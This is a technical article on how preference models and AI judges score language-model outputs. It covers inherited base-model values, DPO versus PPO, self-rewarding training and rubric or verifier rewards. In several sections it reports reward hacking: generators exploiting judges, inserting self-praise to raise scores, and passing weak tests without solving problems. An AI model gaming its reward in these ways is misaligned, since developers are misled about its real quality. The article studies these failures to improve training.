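The second dictionary covers five moral themes. When the question asked for the best thing, words about authority and fairness ranked higher with Llama, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher with Gemma. When it asked for the worst thing, only the pattern for care clearly reversed. The patterns for authority, loyalty and sanctity were the same for both questions, which suggests that one group of models scored those words higher whatever the question was. The results for agency, communion and care are therefore better evidence of a difference in values.

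The ten models also differed in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The 54 questions were all rewordings of two questions, so they aren't 54 independent tests.

### The same difference before any preference training

If preference models inherit these values, the language models they are built on should show them too. Christian and colleagues took 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both the Llama and Gemma tokenizers. They ranked the nouns by the probability that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assigned to each as the answer. The versions fine-tuned to follow instructions showed the same difference as the preference models. The versions that had only been pretrained showed it too, so post-training can't have created it.

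The researchers also looked for the largest differences across the two families' shared vocabulary of about 85,500 tokens. For this they used the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty, which can be rearranged to give the reward that would turn one model into another. Treating Gemma as the reference model and Llama as the result of training gives

r(y) = β log ( P_Llama(y) / P_Gemma(y) ) + constant

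This reward can be large for tokens that neither model would ever write. If Llama gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion and Gemma gives it one in a trillion, the logarithm is 6.9. A sensible word with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 has a logarithm of only 1.4. The researchers therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

score(y) = ½ × ( P_Llama(y) + P_Gemma(y) ) × log ( P_Llama(y) / P_Gemma(y) )

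The sensible word now scores 0.35 and the nonsense token almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority. When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

In the comparison of Llama with Gemma on the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest, a formatting symbol scored lowest, and "Love" scored second lowest. The researchers then compared instruction-tuned Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap mostly widened as the models got larger. A larger base model from the same family therefore seems unlikely to remove the difference.

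### How much training on comparisons removes

The ten public models differed in training data and method as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and settings for both. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and searched the whole vocabulary of each saved version.

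When the two preference models were trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps, and then stayed about the same. The Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower. The Llama-based model came to rank "marriages" and "families" higher, and "accuracy" and "decision" lower. The comparisons were moving both models towards similar values, but the models stopped changing before their values matched.

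The researchers trained further pairs of preference models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection. More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but closing most of it took about 100,000. The choice of collection made little difference. However, a preference model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap from the others remained after 106,000 comparisons, and may have widened in the Skywork run.

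Two public preference models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a training method meant to preserve the base model's ability to write, and it may also preserve the base model's values. The number of comparisons needed to remove such differences therefore seems to depend on both the base model and the training method.

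The researchers used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. This may also have preserved some of the difference. Training the whole network might remove more of what the preference model inherits, but they didn't test this.

### From single words to a trained generator

These results are limited because the training runs used models of only 2 and 3 billion parameters and tracked only agency and communion. One-word answers are also unlike the full replies that preference models learn from, so the base model may influence their scores more than those of ordinary answers. The group's earlier study found similar patterns in answers of two and nine tokens, but those are still short.

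Christian and colleagues also didn't train a generator against any of these preference models. They report how words ranked, which doesn't show how far apart the scores were. The effect on a generator depends on that gap and on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

For example, suppose people like two answers equally, one about freedom and one about love, and the reference model writes them 60% and 40% of the time. One preference model scores the freedom answer 0.2 higher, which corresponds to a prediction that 55% of people would choose it. With β at 0.05, the best generator under the penalty writes the freedom answer 98.8% of the time. If a preference model with a different base scores the love answer 0.2 higher instead, the best generator writes the freedom answer 2.7% of the time. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but a small inherited difference in scores can still cause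 a much larger difference in what the generator writes.

The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps the generator close to the reference model. When the generator and the preference model come from the same base, the reference model may already be biased toward the freedom answer, and the preference model then adds to that bias. A preference model from another base might offset the bias or replace it with a different one.

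### Skills that come with the base

Preference models also inherit abilities. When Malik and colleagues trained preference models from different bases on the same mixture of comparisons, the scores on their benchmark varied by subject:

| Base of the preference model | Average | Maths | Safety | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 64.9 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 72.0 |
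| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 69.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 74.7 |
| Tülu 3 70B SFT | 72.2 | 67.8 | 86.9 | 80.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 81.3 |

The preference model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6% on maths, higher than both of the 70-billion-parameter ones, which fits the Qwen models' own strength in the subject. But the maths section has only 183 questions. The Qwen-based model got 131 right, compared with 128 and 124 for the larger models, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. Its 18-question lead over the Llama-based model of similar size is more convincing.

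Much of the advantage in maths existed before post-training, since the two pretrained-only bases already differed by seven points. The advantage also depended on the comparisons, as the Qwen-based model's maths score fell to 64.5 when the researchers used only the Tülu collection. On safety, the Qwen base scored almost ten points below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, compared far more bases, training preference models from 40 chat models of up to about 10 billion parameters on the same small dataset and testing them on the original RewardBench. Llama 3 models were then the usual choice and accounted for half of the benchmark's top 30 entries. Replacing a Llama 3 model with the best base of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models did consistently better than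 their Llama counterparts.

Both groups found that a fine-tuned base works better than one that has only been pretrained, but their results differ for the later stages of post-training. In Ahrabian and colleagues' tests, the score rose from 72.9 with plain Llama 3.1 8B to 84.2 after Tülu's supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 81.6 after direct preference optimisation and 80.2 after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found almost no change in the average over the same stages, but safety fell and factual accuracy rose. The two groups used different comparisons and benchmarks, which may explain the difference.

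As the PPO runs in the previous section showed, though, the preference model with the highest benchmark score can still train a poor generator.

### Judges that favour their own text

A preference model built on the same base model as the generator could also favour the generator's style. Most of the evidence for this comes from generative judges, not from preference models trained on comparisons.

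*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to summarise news articles, then used each model to judge the summaries. Each model tended to favour its own summaries over those by people and by the other models. Differences in quality can't fully explain this. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gives its own a 55% chance, at least one of those figures must be too high, because they add up to more than 100%. The corresponding figures added up to more than 100% for each pair of models.

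Language models seem to prefer their own text partly because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time without special training. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text, the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred it. In one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels that said who wrote each summary reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. But the judges were unreliable. Reversing the order of the same two summaries changed GPT-4's choice 25% of the time and Llama 2's 89% of the time.

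The effect extends to related models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measures how much two models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for chance, and finds that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. It also finds that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. A judge from another company may therefore be less independent than it seems.

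Malik and colleagues looked for the same bias in trained preference models. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with preference models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen. Each group of preference models ranked answers from its own base or family slightly higher than the other groups did. The pattern held when the researchers separated the preference models by training data. The answers had no human ratings, so the test can't show which group was closer to people's preferences.

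A preference model that slightly favors the generator's style may do little harm in reinforcement learning, because every answer comes from the same generator. If all the answers get the same bonus, it cancels out when the algorithm compares them. The bias matters more if the most typical answers get the largest bonus, because training would discourage the generator from changing its style. It also matters when developers use the preference model to compare different generators.

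### Preference models from the same pretraining run

Failing to notice the generator's mistakes would be a more serious problem than favouring its style. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that shared pretraining leads to shared mistakes. The Google researchers pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. Copies of the same size differed only in their random starting weights and in which part of the same text collection they saw. For each task, the researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same comparisons, producing 25 preference models of each size.

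The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they often disagreed about which of many answers was best. Two 3-billion-parameter models from the same pretraining run chose the same summary out of 64 about 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models from different runs and less than 2% for random guessing.

The researchers also had one preference model choose the best of 64 summaries and others score its choice:

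| Model scoring the chosen summary | Average score with no selection | Average score for the best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 0.67 | 2.88 |
| Another from the same pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.63 |
| One from a different pretraining run | 0.67 | 2.35 |

About 76% of the apparent improvement remained when it was measured with a preference model from a different pretraining run, compared with 89% for one from the same run. The 13-point difference probably reflects mistakes shared by the two related models. Developers who check one preference model with another from the same pretraining run will therefore tend to overestimate the improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had used such a check. Bai and colleagues trained their two preference models on separate comparisons, but the underlying language models had been pretrained on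 the same data.

### What an ensemble can and can't correct

One way to reduce such mistakes is to use an ensemble, a group of preference models whose scores are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues compared a single preference model with two kinds of ensemble, each of which averaged the scores of five models. The first two rows show how often the chosen answer beat an ordinary one from the same generator, using preference models with 3 billion parameters. The last two show the quality of conversational answers after reinforcement learning against the smallest preference models, with 220 million parameters:

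| Test | Single model | Five from one pretraining run | Five from different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 summaries | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Best of 32 conversational answers | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Building an ensemble from preference models with different pretraining runs helped most when the KL penalty was weak. Halving the penalty's weight, β, caused severe overoptimisation with a single preference model and with an ensemble from one pretraining run, but performance dropped much less with the ensemble from different runs.

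The researchers measured quality in all these tests with a larger T5 preference model. It was trained on the same comparisons, so it may have made some of the same mistakes. They therefore repeated part of the test with PaLM 2, a Google language model that wasn't trained on the comparisons. The results confirmed that different pretraining runs helped with summaries, but showed no significant difference between the two ensembles in choosing conversational answers. They also showed more overoptimisation than the T5 model's measurements had.

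The extra computation an ensemble needs could instead go to a single larger model. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, an ensemble of five models with 770 million parameters each, from different pretraining runs, won 85.0% of the time, while one model with 3 billion parameters won 85.3%. Variety and size were about equally useful for a similar total number of parameters, but most developers can't afford to pretrain five models.

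Ensembles didn't correct mistakes that every member made. In the comparison data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected conversational answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, or against any of three of its five members, roughly half the answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original post. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which left less room for factual errors.

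All the members had learned from the same comparisons, and they made similar mistakes on answers unlike any in those comparisons. Changing the pretraining run doesn't help with that, so developers still need fresh comparisons.

### Weighing a common start against independence

For PPO, the measured benefit of starting the preference model and the generator from the same language model is larger than any measured harm. It raised scores by three to six points in Malik and colleagues' closest comparisons, while the bias towards a base model's own answers was slight. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because the nine tests after PPO covered skills such as maths and factual recall, and wouldn't show whether training had reinforced the generator's existing style or values.

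Their experiment also didn't compare a preference model that shared a starting point with the generator to an independent one, because even the Llama-based preference models shared the Tülu generator's pretraining and so weren't an independent check on its mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining only among preference models. Their generators came from separate models, so they didn't test whether a preference model misses more mistakes when it shares pretraining with the generator.

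Until someone tests this, a reasonable approach is to train against a preference model from the generator's lineage and check the results with people and with a preference model from a different pretraining run. The second model's scores don't enter the reward, so it doesn't need to work well in PPO. If its scores stop rising while the first model's keep rising, training has probably started to exploit mistakes that the second model doesn't share.

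### An experiment that would measure both

Researchers could measure the benefit and the harm together by building a generator and a preference model from each of two pretrained models. They would train both preference models on the same comparisons, rescale their scores to the same spread, then train each generator against each preference model. Using GRPO would avoid differences between value networks, because GRPO doesn't use one.

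Each of the four combinations needs two measurements. The first is the quality of the trained generator's answers, according to people who don't know which generator wrote them. The second is how often the preference model scores one of the generator's mistakes above a correct answer, on questions where people have established which answer is right. For either measurement, the effect of a shared base is

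effect = ½ × [ (A with A) + (B with B) − (A with B) − (B with A) ]

The subtraction matters because one base may simply be better than the other. Each generator and each preference model appears once in a matched pair and once in a mixed pair, so any general advantage cancels out. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Generator and preference model | Answer quality | Mistakes scored above correct answers |
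|---|---|---|
| A with A | 62 | 30% |
| B with B | 61 | 26% |
| A with B | 60 | 24% |
| B with A | 58 | 22% |

In this example, a shared base improves quality by 2.5 points, but the share of the generator's mistakes that the preference model misses also rises by 5 percentage points. Researchers would need to run each combination several times to rule out chance.

Eisenstein and colleagues have published all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, so a first version of the experiment using them would need fairly little compute. The five models of each size share a design and tokenizer and differ only in their pretraining run. A second version using Llama and Qwen would test base models with different pretraining data and post-training, which is the situation developers face in practice.

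## When can a separate preference model be left out?

A developer can leave out the separate preference model if there is another way to tell good answers from bad ones. The developer can train the generator directly on the human comparisons, have it score its own answers, have another language model judge them, or check them with a program. Checking with a program is the most reliable of these methods, but it only works for tasks with checkable answers.

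### Training directly on comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a generator on comparisons without a preference model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the best generator under a KL penalty, which "How does reinforcement learning use the score?" derives. Rearranging that formula gives an answer's score in terms of the best generator's probabilities:

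r(x, y) = β log [ P\*(y | x) / P_reference(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it too expensive to compute. But it is the same for any two answers to one prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β log [ P\*(A | x) / P_reference(A | x) ] − β log [ P\*(B | x) / P_reference(B | x) ]

The Bradley–Terry rule needs only this gap. Rafailov and colleagues therefore put the gap into the usual preference-model loss, with the probabilities of the generator in training in place of P\*:

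loss = −log σ( β log [ P(chosen) / P_reference(chosen) ] − β log [ P(rejected) / P_reference(rejected) ] )

The quantity β log [ P(y) / P_reference(y) ], called the implicit reward, replaces the preference model's score. It is positive if the generator is more likely than the reference model to write the answer y.

For example, let β be 0.1, and suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%. Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter:

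| | P(chosen) | P(rejected) | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Predicted preference for chosen | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 4% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 4% | 1% | 0.07 | −0.14 | 55% | 0.59 |
| Both fall | 1% | 0.25% | −0.07 | −0.28 | 55% | 0.59 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although both answers are less likely in the last row. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. In PPO, the generator would generate some of those answers and the preference model would score them. DPO trains only on the answers in the dataset, so its loss is the same whether the other answers are good or bad.

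Each update is proportional to the probability given to the wrong choice, as in preference-model training. That probability is 50% in the first row and 45% in the other two. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could make the generator's output degenerate.

DPO needs only two of PPO's four networks, the generator and the reference model, and the generator produces no text during training. But DPO cannot learn from prompts that have no comparisons.

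### DPO against PPO

In the first tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open language model, on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's beat them 57% of the time. When people compared DPO's summaries with PPO's, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time.

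However, the PPO baseline may have been weak. In another test, which trained a language model to write positive film reviews, PPO did worse than DPO even when its reward came from the same classifier that measured success. Both methods have the same optimum, and the classifier's scores were correct by definition, so PPO must have optimised the reward less well.

Ivison and colleagues made a closer comparison on Tülu 2 13B, giving both methods the same labelled data. These are the averages over their 11 benchmarks, on which the generator had scored 56.8 before training:

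| Comparisons | DPO | PPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO's average lead over DPO is small, at 0.7 points, but it led on all five datasets, which would happen about 3% of the time if the two methods were equally good. PPO was 2.9 points better on coding and 1.3 points better on reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. It was also 2.3 points better on safety, almost entirely because of the Chatbot Arena data, which lowered the generator's safety score from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO.

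The choice of comparisons mattered much more than the algorithm, since DPO's average varied by over six points between datasets. A team with little compute would therefore lose little by using DPO and focusing on better comparisons. Malik and colleagues' results are consistent with this, as their best PPO run averaged only 0.4 points more than a DPO version of the same generator.

### Why two stages can beat one

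It is surprising that a separate preference model helps, because it learns only from the comparisons, and the answers that the generator writes later add no new human judgement. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training against a separate preference model leads to the same generator as training directly on the comparisons, if optimisation is perfect and the preference model can represent exactly the same scores as the generator's implicit reward.

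In practice, Swamy and colleagues found that using a separate preference model gave better results. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss both with and without a preference model so that the algorithm couldn't explain the difference. One generator trained directly on the human comparisons. The other wrote 25 summaries of each post, a preference model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. The second generator's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The preference model could also improve a generator already trained with DPO on the same comparisons.

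A separate preference model may help because judging text is often easier to learn than writing it. Similarly, checking a route through a maze only requires recognising that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while finding one requires choosing the right direction at every junction. If the preference model can learn a simple rule from limited data, reinforcement learning only has to search among generators that are best under some simple rule. DPO has to search among all generators, including many that fit the comparisons by accident.

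DPO's implicit reward doesn't have this advantage because it is a sum over tokens. For that sum to be accurate, the generator must learn how promising every next token is, which is the same problem as learning to write. Swamy and colleagues found that ordinary preference models predicted held-out comparisons better than implicit rewards did, even with the same starting weights and data.

If this explanation is correct, the gap should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. When summaries were limited to two words, a round of training with the preference model improved the DPO generator's win rate by at most about one point. When they measured quality by ROUGE-L, which rewards overlap with a human-written summary, the preference model didn't help. Scoring by ROUGE-L requires knowing the human summary, and a generator that knew it could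 copy it.

Both results fit the explanation, but each could have another cause. Two-word summaries can't differ much in quality, so there may have been little to gain. In the ROUGE-L test, the preference model may have been too inaccurate to be useful. Swamy and colleagues did find evidence against some rival explanations. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts in the second stage barely improved the result, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from having more training examples.

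The experiment also shows that a developer can drop PPO and keep the preference model.

### The generator as its own judge

A language model that follows instructions can also follow an instruction to mark an answer. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used this to train Llama 2 70B on its own marks. Each round went as follows:

1. Another language model writes new prompts.
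2. The generator writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same generator marks each answer out of five, three times over, and a program averages the marks.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest marks become a training pair, unless they tie.
5. DPO trains the generator on these pairs.

Under the marking instruction, an answer gets one point each for being relevant, addressing most of the question, being useful, being clear and well organised, and showing expert knowledge.

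Two rounds of training raised the generator's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 9.9% to 20.4%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The generator's own agreement with human rankings also rose slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7%. But most of its improvement as a judge came before the first round, when Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,630 example assessments that agreed with human rankings. That raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%.

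Length may explain part of the improvement. After two rounds, the answers were 2.3 times as long, and Rafailov and colleagues had found that GPT-4 chose long, repetitive summaries more often than people did. Maths and reasoning improved less than other subjects, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

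### The objection to a fixed referee

A frozen preference model may also become too weak for the generator it trains. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, argue that when a "player" keeps improving and its "referee" doesn't, the referee limits how good the player can get. Their method, from the Chinese company Moore Threads, trains one model to do both jobs, using GRPO on batches that mix three tasks:

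| Task | What the model does | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | Solves the problem | A rule-based check |
| Answers with a known ranking | Scores the answers | Agreement with the ranking |
| Open-ended prompts | Writes eight answers, then scores them | Its own scores |

For the ranking task, the reward is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Four answers make six pairs, so a ranking with one pair reversed gets a reward of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The model trains on only the first two tasks for 100 steps before it starts to score its own answers.

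Lu and colleagues compared this with two separate referees, an ordinary preference model and a generative judge. All versions started from Qwen2.5-7B. AlpacaEval measures how well a model follows instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Referee for open-ended prompts | AlpacaEval | Average on maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.6 | 24.7 |
| Separate preference model | 36.4 | 32.1 |
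| Separate generative judge | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| The generator itself | 44.8 | 35.7 |

These results are promising, but they don't show that the gains came from the referee improving during training. The combined model also trained on human comparisons, while the generators with separate referees didn't. A better control would freeze a copy of the combined model after its first 100 steps and use that copy as the referee. When training started from Qwen3-8B, the combined model was still better on AlpacaEval but no better at maths.

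The paper also reports that the combined model became a better judge than the separate one, scoring 85.2 against 83.6 on RewardBench. But the version that scored 85.2 never trained on open-ended prompts, so it never learned from its own scores. It improved by training on maths and code problems together with the known rankings. A version trained without the rankings scored only 62.4, so the method still needed human comparisons even without a separate preference model.

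Developers can also deal with an outdated referee by retraining a separate preference model on fresh labels, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic.

### When the judge drifts with the generator

If the generator and the judge are the same model, training can reinforce the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge overrates evasive answers, training makes the generator write more of them, and the same update also changes the judge.

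Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how much this matters. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on a safety task with its own judgements, which initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time. They then reversed some of these judgements on purpose and compared a judge that changed with the generator to a frozen copy. Both runs had the same first update, and the table shows how much further the quality of the answers fell in the next two rounds:

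| Initial agreement with GPT-5 | Judge changes with the generator | Frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17.0% | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

Most of the damage came from letting the judge change. When the researchers left the judgements alone, quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2% and agreement with GPT-5 rose to 91.1%. Self-judging therefore works if the judge starts out accurate enough, but how accurate it must be differs between models and tasks.

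Freezing the judge doesn't entirely remove the problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems in a format that discouraged it from reasoning first, which kept its accuracy at about 21%. After training on its own verdicts, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted many more of the wrong answers than before, as did judges built on two other models, Llama and Gemma.

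When Zhou replaced the verdicts with an answer key and kept everything else the same, this inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by three points.

The judge can overstate accuracy by no more than the share of answers that are wrong. When the generator could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy was only nine points. A generator can therefore judge itself most safely on tasks it already does well, but it also has the least to learn from those tasks.

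Zhou found that in maths, the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before assessing the generator's, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. The method doesn't help with a poem or a piece of advice, because there is no single answer to compare.

### Turning a written verdict into a reward

A generative judge produces text, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The simplest solution is to ask for a mark, as Yuan and colleagues did. Another is to give the judge a rubric and have it decide whether the answer meets each criterion. *Rubric Dropout* then calculates the reward as a weighted average:

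R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for telling the patient to seek urgent care, 3 for naming the likely cause and 2 for plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 7/10, or 0.7.

A rubric makes the judge's mistakes easier to see. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger judge from another model family to mark the same answers, then counts the criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. A gap between the two judges that widens during training is the warning sign.

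The judge can also compare answers. In one method in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model predicts what an AI agent will observe next, and the judge compares the real observation with two predictions, one from the model in training and one from its starting checkpoint. The reward is 1 if the prediction from the model in training is closer to the real observation and 0 otherwise.

The judge's probability that an answer is correct can also be used as the reward. This works only if the judge is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with such a judge. The judge's probabilities differed from the true accuracy by an average of 0.07, compared with 0.14 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward it gave never rose above the generator's true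 accuracy, so the generator didn't learn to exploit the judge. But the judge was tested on questions with an answer key, and its calibration would be much harder to check on open-ended writing.

### What reasoning adds and what it costs

A judge that reasons before its verdict can be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained generators against judges with and without reasoning, then had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, assess the answers. Both groups of generators ended up with nearly the maximum reward from their own judges. The stronger model's scores kept rising for generators trained against reasoning judges but showed severe reward hacking in the other group.

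This looks better than the experiments mentioned earlier, in which reasoning judges lost much of their advantage once a generator trained against them. However, the improvement was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sudden, which suggests that the generators had discovered a new strategy. Human readers would have to judge whether that strategy is better writing or a trick that fools the stronger model too.

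Reasoning also takes a lot of computation, because the judge has to write its assessment token by token. Yuan and colleagues' judge could write up to 100 words per assessment and marked each of four answers three times, which is up to 1,200 words for every prompt. They limited the computation by marking answers between rounds of training, and the first round needed fewer than 4,000 pairs. PPO would need a verdict on every answer, and InstructGPT's run used 256,000 answers. The combined model in *URPO* uses somewhat less computation by scoring all eight answers in one assessment.

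### How developers train a judge

A judge must learn to write assessments, which human comparisons don't contain. Yuan and colleagues had a fine-tuned model write assessments of answers that people had already ranked. They kept only the assessments whose scores matched the human ranking, then trained the judge to imitate them. Too many answers were getting a 4, the most common score, so they also discarded some of the assessments that gave it.

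The judge's agreement with human rankings also depends on the instruction it is given. An untrained judge agreed 65.1% of the time when it used the additive five-point scale, but only 26.6% of the time when it used a five-point scale that described levels of quality.

Lu and colleagues instead trained their separate judge by reinforcement learning, using the same reward for correct rankings as in the combined model. The judge scored 83.6 on RewardBench, compared with 79.7 for the ordinary preference model. It was much better on safety but nine points worse on the harder chat questions. The judge saw all the answers side by side, while the preference model scored them separately, so the difference may not come from the written assessment alone.

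### Tests and answer keys

For maths, a program can extract the final answer and compare it with the known solution. For code, it can run the submitted code on test cases. A reliable check stays accurate on unusual answers, so it avoids the main cause of overoptimisation.

Running the code also catches mistakes that reading it doesn't. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write programs and judge them without running them. The model accepted about 58% of them, although only 30% passed the tests. It misjudged programs that had a clean structure but gave wrong results.

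A check can still miss errors it doesn't test for. A maths answer can be correct even if the working is wrong, and a program can pass every test but fail on other inputs. If the tests are weak enough, a generator can learn to pass them without solving the problem.

A right-or-wrong check also gives GRPO no training signal when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, as happened in 57% of the groups in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

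Open-ended writing has no single correct answer. A program can check that a condolence letter is under 200 words, but not that it is kind. Comparing the letter with a human-written one would penalise good letters with different wording, as ROUGE does with summaries. Training only on checkable tasks doesn't seem to teach open-ended writing either. When Lu and colleagues left open-ended prompts out of their combined model's training, its AlpacaEval score fell ten points during training, to 31.4, even though its maths improved.

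### What developers say they use

Lu and colleagues say the standard arrangement uses fixed rules for reasoning tasks and a separate, frozen preference model for following instructions. DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, is a well-known example. Swamy and colleagues note that developers of the most capable models generally still train a preference model and then use it in reinforcement learning, even though DPO is simpler.

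Developers' own accounts differ in how much they reveal:

| Developer and model | Tasks with a checkable result | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Moore Threads, *URPO* | Rule-based checks | The generator's own scores |
| Alibaba, *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Rule-based checks for part of the reward | A generative judge |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o update of April 2025 | Not stated | Several reward signals, including users' thumbs ratings |

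Moore Threads gives the most detail, including the datasets and their proportions, but its paper describes a research method, not a commercial assistant.

According to its report, Alibaba combines a judge with rules because the model could insert phrases praising its own prediction, which raised the judge's score without making the prediction more accurate. The rules give no credit for self-praise where the environment's output is fully determined. But they supply only a fraction of the reward, so self-praise can still raise the part that comes from the judge.

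OpenAI discloses much less. Its account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update doesn't identify the primary reward signal or give the weight of each signal, so outsiders can't tell from it whether one of the most widely used assistants was trained with a separate preference model.
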